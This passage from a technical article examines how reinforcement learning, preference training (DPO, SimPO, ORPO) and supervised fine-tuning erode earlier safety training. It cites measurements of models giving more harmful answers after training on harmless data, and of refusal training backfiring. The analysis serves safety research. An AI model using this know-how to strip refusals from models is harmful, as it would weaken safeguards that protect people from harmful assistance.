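The bound is correct but very loose. With rewards from 0 to 1, responses of 1,000 tokens and a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token, it allows a loss of 0.71, or 71 percentage points of accuracy. To guarantee a loss of no more than 5 points, the divergence would have to stay below 0.000005 nats per token. The bound is loose because KL includes every change in the text, including rewording that leaves the answer the same, and a guarantee must hold even if the whole change affects the answer.

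A small divergence on old prompts is therefore enough to protect an old task, but a large one doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it. The bound can't predict how much a model will forget, and it gives no guarantee when KL is measured only on the new prompts.

### Why new prompts can miss a change on old ones

For a small weight change $\delta$, Luo and colleagues approximate the divergence on old prompts as

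$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's outputs on those prompts are to each weight and combination of weights. The same approximation holds on new prompts with a different $F$. A change can therefore be nearly invisible on mathematics problems and large on something else.

A model with two weights can show this. Suppose it answers yes or no, and the log-odds of "yes" are $w_1$ on a new prompt, $3w_1+w_2$ on one old prompt and $w_2$ on another. It starts with $w_1=0$ and $w_2=2.2$, so it says "yes" half the time on the new prompt and 90% of the time on both old ones. Training then lowers $w_1$ to −0.5, which makes the model say "no" more often on the new prompt.

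| Prompt | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 38% | 0.03 |
| Old, uses both weights | 90% | 67% | 0.15 |
| Old, uses only $w_2$ | 90% | 90% | 0 |

If "yes" is correct on both old prompts, the model has lost 23 points on one and nothing on the other. The divergence on the new prompt is 0.03 nats in either case, so a penalty there would have opposed the change only weakly.

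The example also suggests why the law fitted ParityMNIST so well. When the old and new tasks stay the same across hundreds of runs, a given shift on the new task tends to bring a similar shift on the old one, so KL on the new task predicts forgetting well. That relation can vary when researchers compare different pairs of tasks, as Chen and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues likewise write that KL on the current task can stand in for forgetting only if the old and new tasks are close enough. This variation also limits what *Denser ≠ Better* can conclude about forgetting, because the paper proves only the extra distance and assumes the law.

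Shenfeld and colleagues made one comparison on text unrelated to the training prompts. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to RL and SFT models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, and compared their internal representations with the starting model's. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. In this experiment, RL therefore changed the model's representations less on unrelated text too.

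Luo and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks directly. After each stage, they sampled answers from earlier versions of the model and calculated how far the current model had diverged from those versions on them. The divergence was much larger with GSPO than with Continual Policy Optimization, their own method for limiting forgetting, and the model trained with GSPO also forgot more. But two methods are too few to establish a general relationship, and the paper doesn't compare how well old-task and new-task KL predict forgetting in the same runs.

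Developers who lack the original training data could still make a similar measurement. They could write prompts for the abilities they want to keep, including harmful requests the model should refuse, and sample answers from the starting model. They could then check how probable those answers remain during training. Like early stopping, this would cover only the abilities they thought to test.

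## What limits drift in preference training without a reference model?

An RL run with no reference penalty still learns from answers the model has just written. Many forms of preference training lack even this limit on drift, because they use a fixed set of examples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred ("winning") response $y_w$ and a rejected ("losing") response $y_l$. People or a reward model pick the better response before training begins, and training raises its probability relative to the rejected one. The model writes no new text during training, so the examples stay the same as it drifts.

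### The DPO, SimPO and ORPO losses

Preference training usually assumes that people prefer $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is a reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. RLHF fits a reward model to this formula and then runs RL. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces both steps with a single loss. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy in the first section. Solving that formula for the reward gives

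$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The reference matters less in preference training than in RL. DPO combines the reference's two log-probabilities into one fixed number for each pair, the gap between the two responses. That number affects the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction. If training lowers the policy's log-probabilities for both responses by the same amount, the DPO loss doesn't change. The KL constraint can also fail completely when one response always wins, as happens in a dataset that compares each pair only once.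 In that case, *SLIME* (2026) recounts, DPO's implicit reward tends toward infinity and training ignores the constraint.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference and used the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, β only scales the reward, and γ is a target margin. Dividing by length corrects for the lower total log-probabilities of longer responses. The reward is also meant to match what guides the model when it generates a response, since no reference is present then. Among training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own reward, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. Dropping the reference cut training time by about 20%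 compared with a standard DPO implementation.

SimPO's target margin doesn't hold the model near its starting point, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists it as SimPO's form of regularization. With β at 2 and γ at 1, a pair's gradient weight stays above half its maximum until the preferred response's average log-probability is 0.5 nats per token higher than the other's. For two 200-token responses, that is a total gap of 100 nats. The loss keeps falling after the gap passes the margin. In contrast, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that keeps the reference, squares the distance from its target gap, so overshooting the target raises the loss.

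Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, added a preference term to ordinary SFT. If $p(y)$ is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term in ORPO's loss trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and λ sets the weight of the comparison between the preferred and rejected responses. The imitation term limits drift, but it ties the model to the responses in the dataset, not to its own earlier behaviour. ORPO is designed to start from a pretrained model and replace both SFT and preference training. When it is used this way, there may be no earlier safety training to lose.

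### One pair under each loss

Suppose both responses each have ten tokens and a starting log-probability of −10, and the reference is the starting model. The table compares two possible changes, with β = 0.1 for DPO, and β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO.

| | Log-probability of preferred | Log-probability of rejected | DPO loss | SimPO loss | ORPO loss, λ = 0.1 | ORPO loss, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
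| Start | −10 | −10 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Both become likelier | −8 | −9 | 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| Both become less likely | −12 | −20 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.23 | 1.51 |

The DPO and SimPO losses fall the most in the last row, where the preferred response has become about 7 times less likely and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, other responses must have become more likely, but neither loss measures which ones. DPO's reference model doesn't help, because the loss uses its probabilities only for these two responses.

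With ORPO, the effect on the loss of making both responses less likely depends on λ, the weight on the preference term. When λ is 0.1, the imitation term dominates and the loss rises. When λ is 1, the loss falls from 1.69 to 1.51, although making both responses more likely would lower it further.

### Why SimPO doesn't usually drift far

Meng and colleagues say that SimPO avoids catastrophic forgetting without a KL term because the learning rate is small, the preference data cover many domains and tasks, and language models are robust when they learn from new data. The last reason is closer to restating the result than explaining it.

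The learning rates were small, from $3\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, at most a twentieth of the rate the team used for SFT. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, so a run had roughly 480 updates. By the reasoning in the second section, few weights could have moved by more than about 0.0005. Piskorz and colleagues' finding that the learning rate strongly affects forgetting in distillation also supports this part of the explanation.

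SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, which may be because the training data covered only chemistry questions. Meng and colleagues didn't test how breadth of data or learning rate affects forgetting, and their KL experiment varied β instead.

In that experiment, the team trained Mistral-7B with DPO and SimPO and measured KL divergence from the reference on held-out preferred responses. SimPO's divergence was "reasonably small", and raising β reduced divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO at high values. A smaller β gave better chat results despite the larger divergence, and the team suggests that staying close to a weak reference may not be worthwhile. Like the reference penalty, this measurement covers only the kind of text used in training.

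The SimPO paper also warns that training could in principle reach a low loss while the model's outputs degenerate. This didn't appear in experiments with well-tuned settings, but removing the division by length came close to causing it. The model then wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a later version of the chat test in earlier sections, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

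### Knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness

Meng and colleagues tested four models before and after preference training. Two were base models that the team had trained with SFT, and two were chat models that their developers had already post-trained. For the chat models, the team built new preference pairs by sampling five answers per prompt from the starting model and keeping the best and worst. These pairs began close to the model's own behaviour, but the team didn't refresh them during training.

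Broad knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changed. SimPO's largest loss was 1.4 points, and DPO's was 1.6. Results varied much more on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base, GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral chat, GSM8K | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 base, GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
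| Llama 3 chat, GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |
| Mistral base, TruthfulQA | 40.4 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral chat, TruthfulQA | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 base, TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3 chat, TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 54.4 |

SimPO lowered the mathematics score of every model by 5 to 18 points. But DPO, which uses a reference model, lowered the score slightly more than SimPO did on both Mistral base and Llama 3 chat, so having a reference didn't reliably prevent the decline.

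An imitation term seems to matter more. The team compared nine methods on Llama 3 chat. The four with an imitation term and no reference lost 1.3 to 4.1 points on GSM8K, while the other five, SimPO and four methods with a reference, lost 10.5 to 24.8. An imitation term doesn't always prevent a large drop, though. On Mistral base, RRHF has one and still fell from 28.1 to 4.8.

Meng and colleagues then added an imitation term to SimPO, using the Llama 3 chat model and preference labels from a stronger reward model. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, which is a large loss for a developer who cares mainly about chat quality.

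Some of the measured loss in mathematics may come from the test setup. The team lists mismatched chat templates among the possible causes, along with the training data and settings. The correct solutions may also have become less likely, as in the last row of the made-up example. This would be especially harmful in mathematics, where changing one token can make a right answer wrong.

SimPO raised TruthfulQA scores for all four models, which the SimPO paper treats as a hint that the method could suit safety training. This is weak evidence because TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusals. The paper acknowledges that SimPO doesn't explicitly address safety and that the UltraFeedback dataset focuses mainly on helpfulness.

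### When training on refusals weakens them

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses, and study which responses become more likely instead. They began with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, where each answer is one token. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt.

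Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the change was harmless because other spellings of "yes" took its place. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely because it moves the model's internal representation of the prompt along the difference between the vectors for the two answers. If the answers are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction can favour a quite different answer. Suppose a model placed its answers on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" would push the representation toward agreement, and "Yes" lies furthest in that direction. Razin and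 colleagues prove that if the representation stays fixed in this one-token setting, the preferred answer can't become less likely.

They then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. A judge model identified refusals, which the team always preferred to compliance. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

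After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops were similar on held-out prompts. The team had trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drops. The models had also written the responses themselves, which again suggests that a fixed set of a model's own outputs gives little protection. Unsafe answers also rose at the DPO stage of *Olmo 3*, though not necessarily for the same reason.

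DPO includes a reference, and the team saw the same failure with IPO, which also has one. A reference term therefore doesn't prevent it. The team also tested three remedies for DPO:

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an imitation term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labelled responses from many models | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
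| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the imitation term |

To find the least similar pairs, the researchers summed the model's internal vectors over each response. The similarity score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum, adjusted for response length. Pairs with two responses of the same type, such as two refusals, usually scored as more similar than pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer.

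The last row of the table shows that likelihood displacement isn't always harmful. The preferred refusals became much less likely, yet the models refused more often, presumably because other refusals became more likely. A developer who monitors only the log-probability of preferred responses can't tell this run from the one that damaged safety.

### Does the same happen under SimPO and ORPO?

Razin and colleagues didn't train any model with SimPO, so its effect on refusals is an inference from their equations. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, which gives the shorter response more weight. According to the equations, this adds an upward push on the preferred response when it is the shorter of the two and a downward push when it is longer, so SimPO could cause more or less displacement than DPO, depending on the data. Two refusals of the same length would get equal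 weights, and the analysis of DPO would apply almost unchanged. SimPO should therefore be vulnerable to such pairs, but this still needs to be tested.

When Meng and colleagues increased the margin γ, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell, while chat quality improved at first and then declined. They didn't examine whether harmful answers became more likely.

Razin and colleagues leave the question of ORPO to future work, but the ORPO paper reports displacement measurements for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1 and 0.5, the preferred responses became more likely. At 1.0, both preferred and rejected responses became less likely, as the made-up example allows. The model trained at 1.0 also did worse than the one at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning in MT-Bench, a chat test, but better on role-play and the humanities. MT-Bench has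 only 80 questions across eight categories, so these differences could partly be noise. λ alone doesn't determine whether preferred responses become less likely. In a smaller model trained on other data, they stayed about as likely at λ = 1.0 as under SFT, while the rejected ones became less likely.

That smaller model was trained on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Hong, Lee and Thorne used a reward model to score models trained on this dataset, which gives an overall preference score but not a refusal rate. Their learning rate was $8\times10^{-6}$, eight times the highest that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO, so a very low rate can't have limited drift in ORPO's own runs. If anything in the method did, it was probably the imitation term, which protects refusals only if the preferred responses include them.

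## How much earlier safety training survives later training?

The preference datasets in the previous section were about how a model should answer people, but much of the training that follows safety training has nothing to do with safety. A developer might take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and train it on customer-service replies, medical questions or mathematics problems, with no harmful requests among the examples. Several teams have measured how much of the refusal behaviour remains afterwards, and the results are quite different for SFT and RL.

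### SFT on harmless data

In an influential early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. Each run made one pass through the data. To test safety, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5.

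| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting values for the same model differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Harmful answers increased in all five runs, but even the worst-affected model gave the most harmful kind of answer to less than a third of the requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, which fits what Piskorz and colleagues later found about forgetting in distillation. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

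Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data restored part of the lost safety. Adding 250 of them lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 brought no further improvement (22.1%).

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models using reasoning traces, a kind of training data that has since become common. A trace is a model's written reasoning, and imitating a stronger model's traces can teach a small model to reason at length with few resources. The team trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 traces covering mathematics, code and general reasoning, with no harmful content. They measured harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, and knowledge of safety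 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test.

| Score (%) | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 10.0 | 20.3 | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| SafetyBench | 69.1 | 57.9 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 |

Harmful answers roughly doubled at both sizes while scores on the reasoning tests hardly changed, so the developer would have lost safety for very little gain in reasoning. But the effect, which the team defined as a loss of safety while reasoning holds steady or improves, depends on the model and the data. They didn't find it in Gemma 3 4B, in Ministral 3 3B, in two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, or when they trained the 3B model on a different mathematics dataset. Some of these runs fell outside the definition because reasoning got worse, not because safety held. Gemma's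 safety results were mixed and its AIME scores fell. Ministral lost much of its reasoning ability but gave no more harmful answers on HEx-PHI.

Comparisons between finished models can make the loss look much larger than this. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.35 and Qwen's chat model scored 0.91. Neither model was trained from the other. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to most harmful requests, as the next study shows. The gap may therefore come mostly from safety training that the reasoning model never had.

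Reasoning before answering can also lower a safety score without any training. Qwen3-8B lets users switch its reasoning on and off, and with the same weights, Jia and colleagues measured 0.90 on the deception questions with reasoning off and 0.71 with it on. Comparing a model that answers directly with a later version that reasons first therefore mixes this effect with any change in what the model has retained.

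### RL with verifiable rewards

At Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Duke University, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared eight trained models with the models they started from. Six had gone through RLVR on mathematics or code, and two had gone through SFT on reasoning traces. Every model belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The team used five sets of unsafe prompts:

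- I-BeaverTails, 1,000 harmful prompts of many kinds
- I-CoNa, 178 instructions to produce hate speech
- I-PhysicalSafety, 100 prompts that could lead to physical harm
- Q-Harm, 100 harmful questions
- I-Controversial, 40 prompts on polarising topics such as immigration

One automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harm, and another, the HarmBench classifier, labelled it harmful or not. The team then calculated how much each trained model's results differed from its starting model's on the same prompts.

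| Average change | Harm score (0 to 4) | Harmful answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| After RLVR | −0.02 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.01) | −3.2 (−4.1 to −2.3) |
| After SFT | +0.83 (0.78 to 0.87) | +24.8 (22.7 to 26.7) |

On average, SFT made the models much less safe and RL made them no less safe. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety guardrails, but their scores for individual models support a more qualified claim. The next table combines the five sets into one harmful-answer rate per model, weighting each set by its number of prompts.

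| Starting model | Later training | Reference penalty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Not stated | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Not stated | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | β = 0.0001 | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code (CodeR1) | Not stated | 14.5% | 15.2% |
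| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | β = 0.0001 | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | β = 0.001 | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | None | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | None | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement after RL comes entirely from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other four RL runs, harmful answers rose by about 1 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor test of whether safety training survives, since it gave harmful answers to 60% of the harmful prompts before RL. One of the paper's tables lists the REINFORCE++ run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the text and the list of models both give Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If the table were right, the run's 20-point improvement would be a 25-point worsening.

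Only the Instruct models had been through chat and safety training, so the three RL runs that started from them matter most here. Harmful answers increased most in the 32-billion-parameter model, and nearly all of the increase came from one of the five prompt sets, I-BeaverTails, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That rise is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts. Most of the refusal behaviour survived RL in these runs, far more than survived SFT at the same size.

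But the SFT models also learned far more. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 32-billion-parameter model solved four before training, five after RL, and 18 and 16 after the SFT that produced OpenThinker and s1.1, respectively. The smaller Instruct model went from three to five after RL on mathematics and lost a point on each of two easier tests. Cho and colleagues report no test of ability for CodeR1. Among the RL runs, only those from SimpleRL-Zoo clearly improved a model's mathematics, and they started from models without chat training. A model that learns little usually forgets little, as the earlier comparisons showed, so the gap between 13.8% and 44.1% probably overstates the advantage of RL.

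The study also doesn't show what happens without a reference penalty, because the team used one in all three of its own runs and doesn't say whether the developers of SimpleRL-Zoo and CodeR1 did. Coefficients this small barely constrain a model, so the penalty probably didn't preserve the refusals. A run at β = 0 from the same Instruct models would have settled this.

### A formula for the change in safety

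Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for why safety should survive. It applies the optimal-policy formula from the first section, with success at the task as the reward. For a single prompt, let $g(y)$ be the chance that response $y$ succeeds at the task and $s(y)$ the chance that it is safe. (The paper groups responses into "token paths" that share the same two values, but the algebra is the same.) Safety under the optimal policy is then a weighted average over the reference model's responses:

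$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]},\qquad w(y)=e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Subtracting the reference model's own safety therefore leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

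The paper presents the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof shows that it equals the change itself. Training makes the model safer if safe responses succeed more often than unsafe ones, because the covariance is then positive, and less safe if unsafe responses succeed more often. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change, whatever the value of β.

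With little or no penalty, we need the limit as β approaches zero. Suppose each response either succeeds or fails. The reference model succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and its responses are safe with probability $s_1$ when they succeed and $s_0$ when they fail. Then $w$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for successes and 1 for failures, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]=\frac{\alpha\,e^{1/\beta}s_1+(1-\alpha)\,s_0}{\alpha\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-\alpha)}\;\longrightarrow\;s_1$$

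As β shrinks, the exponential term dominates both sums, and the contribution of failed answers becomes negligible. Safety therefore approaches the reference model's safety among its successful answers, a change of $(1-\alpha)(s_1-s_0)$ from the reference model's overall safety.

Suppose 40% of the reference model's answers succeed, 90% of all its answers are safe, and 80% of the successful ones are safe. Then about 97% of the failed answers must be safe. In the limit, where the model gives only successful answers, safety falls from 90% to 80%. A penalty has to be fairly strong to prevent this. At β = 1, safety still falls to 86%, and at β = 0.1 it is within a hundredth of a point of the limit. Safety falls because the model stops giving the failed answers, which happened to be safer, and not because it learns any new unsafe behaviour.

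Keeping only a model's successful answers for training can lower its average safety on a prompt by at most the share of answers that fail. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on its own responses that pass a safety filter, proves that keeping only those responses changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most one minus the acceptance rate. The same algebra applies to keeping only successful answers. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time could lose at most 1 percentage point of safety on that prompt, while one that succeeds 40% of the time could lose up to 60.

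Cho and colleagues give another worst-case bound, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. In the limit this equals $\sqrt{1/\alpha-1}$. With 40% success the bound is 1.22, or 122 percentage points, which rules nothing out because a rate can change by at most 100 points. The same is true for any prompt on which the reference model succeeds half the time or less. Developers choose many such prompts for RL because the model can still learn from them.

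When β is exactly 0, the limit is only a guide. Training can drift past the nearest correct policy towards whichever successful answer was most likely at the start, as described in the third section. If that answer is unsafe, safety ends up below $s_1$.

### Does the formula apply to harmful requests?

Safety is guaranteed not to change only if success and safety are independent, which Cho and colleagues assume but don't measure. The assumption is harmless on ordinary mathematics problems, where nearly every response is safe, so safety varies too little to covary much with success. But that doesn't show the assumption holds for prompts that are more likely to draw unsafe responses.

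The concern is that later training could change how a model answers harmful requests, even though the training set contains none. Cho and colleagues suggest that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task. All responses to a harmful request then have the same weight $w$, so the formula gives an optimal policy identical to the reference model on that request. By this reasoning, RL could never change a model's behaviour on any prompt outside the training set. Two results contradict this. Luo and colleagues found large losses on old tasks after RL on new ones. In Cho and colleagues' own measurements, harmful answers to I-BeaverTails prompts fell from 62.6% to 38.0% after REINFORCE++ training on mathematics.

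The formula fails here because it optimizes the distribution for each prompt separately, as if every prompt had its own weights. In the two-weight example in the fourth section, a small change on a new prompt came with a large loss on an old prompt that shared a weight with it. If the correct answer on the old prompt were a refusal, that loss would be a serious safety regression, and measuring success and safety on the new prompt would not reveal it.

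Independence also looks doubtful on some training prompts. Suppose a set of coding problems includes computer security exercises, and the model refuses some of them because they resemble requests for help with an attack. Every refusal fails the tests and earns no reward, so no successful response is a refusal. By the formula, refusals on those problems disappear in the limit. The developer may want this for the exercises, but the same weights also produce the refusals to real requests for help with an attack.

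### OLMo 3 at each stage of training

Developers usually train a model on safety examples early, then put it through preference training and RL. The Allen Institute publishes its models from each stage, so outsiders can test the effect of each one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch reasons first. Both start from the same base model and go through SFT, DPO and then RL, which in OLMo 3 has no reference penalty.

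The team collected one answer to each of 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, judged whether the final answer was unsafe. SORRY-Bench also has its own judge, a small model that classifies whether an answer fulfils the request.

| OLMo 3 7B | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
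| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

SFT made both branches much safer than the base model, and most of that improvement remained at the end of training, though how much depends on the test. In the Instruct branch, unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% after RL, an increase from 13 answers to 17 that could easily be chance. On AILuminate, the rate doubled from 4.8% to 9.8%, or from about 58 answers to 118. SFT had lowered the AILuminate rate by 30.6 points and the later stages raised it by 5.0, so about 84% of the improvement remained. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the figure is 76%.

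DPO raised the rate in both branches on every measure. RL then undid most or all of the increase in the Think branch. In the Instruct branch, it lowered the rate slightly on SORRY-Bench and raised it slightly on AILuminate. On this evidence, RL without a reference penalty was less harmful to OLMo 3's refusals than preference training with a reference model. But the RL data covered much more than mathematics, so some of it may have reinforced careful answers.

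At the end of training, the Think branch gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct branch, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Latif and colleagues warn that the two branches differ in training data and objectives, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. Part of it may come from the act of reasoning before answering. When the team tested Qwen3 at four sizes, unsafe final answers were more common with reasoning switched on than off at every size. The increases ranged from 1.7 points at 8 billion parameters, which could be chance, to 9.1 points at 1.7 billion. Effects of that size could explain much of the gap between the OLMo branches even if both had retained the same amount of earlier safety training.

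The Allen Institute also released five RL-Zero models, which it trained with RL from the base model, without SFT. They show how RL affects harmful answers when a model has had no separate safety stage.

| RL-Zero training domain | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
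| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General | 55.7% | 59.3% |

Training on mathematics raised the rate by about 4 points on one test and lowered it by about 4 on the other. This suggests no clear effect and fits the small changes that Cho and colleagues measured in most of their runs. After general training, the model helped with harmful requests much more often, fulfilling 89% of them according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. One plausible reason is that rewarding a model for answering all kinds of requests also makes it better at answering harmful ones.

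The low rates are harder to interpret. The judge counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives real help with the harmful request, so a confused or useless answer counts as safe. The model trained on instruction following may therefore have become less helpful on these requests without learning to refuse them. Latif and colleagues also gave the base model plain text to continue but used a chat format for the later models, which alone could change the rates. They treat the RL-Zero results as descriptions of particular released models, which differ in data and objective, not as measurements of each domain's general effect.

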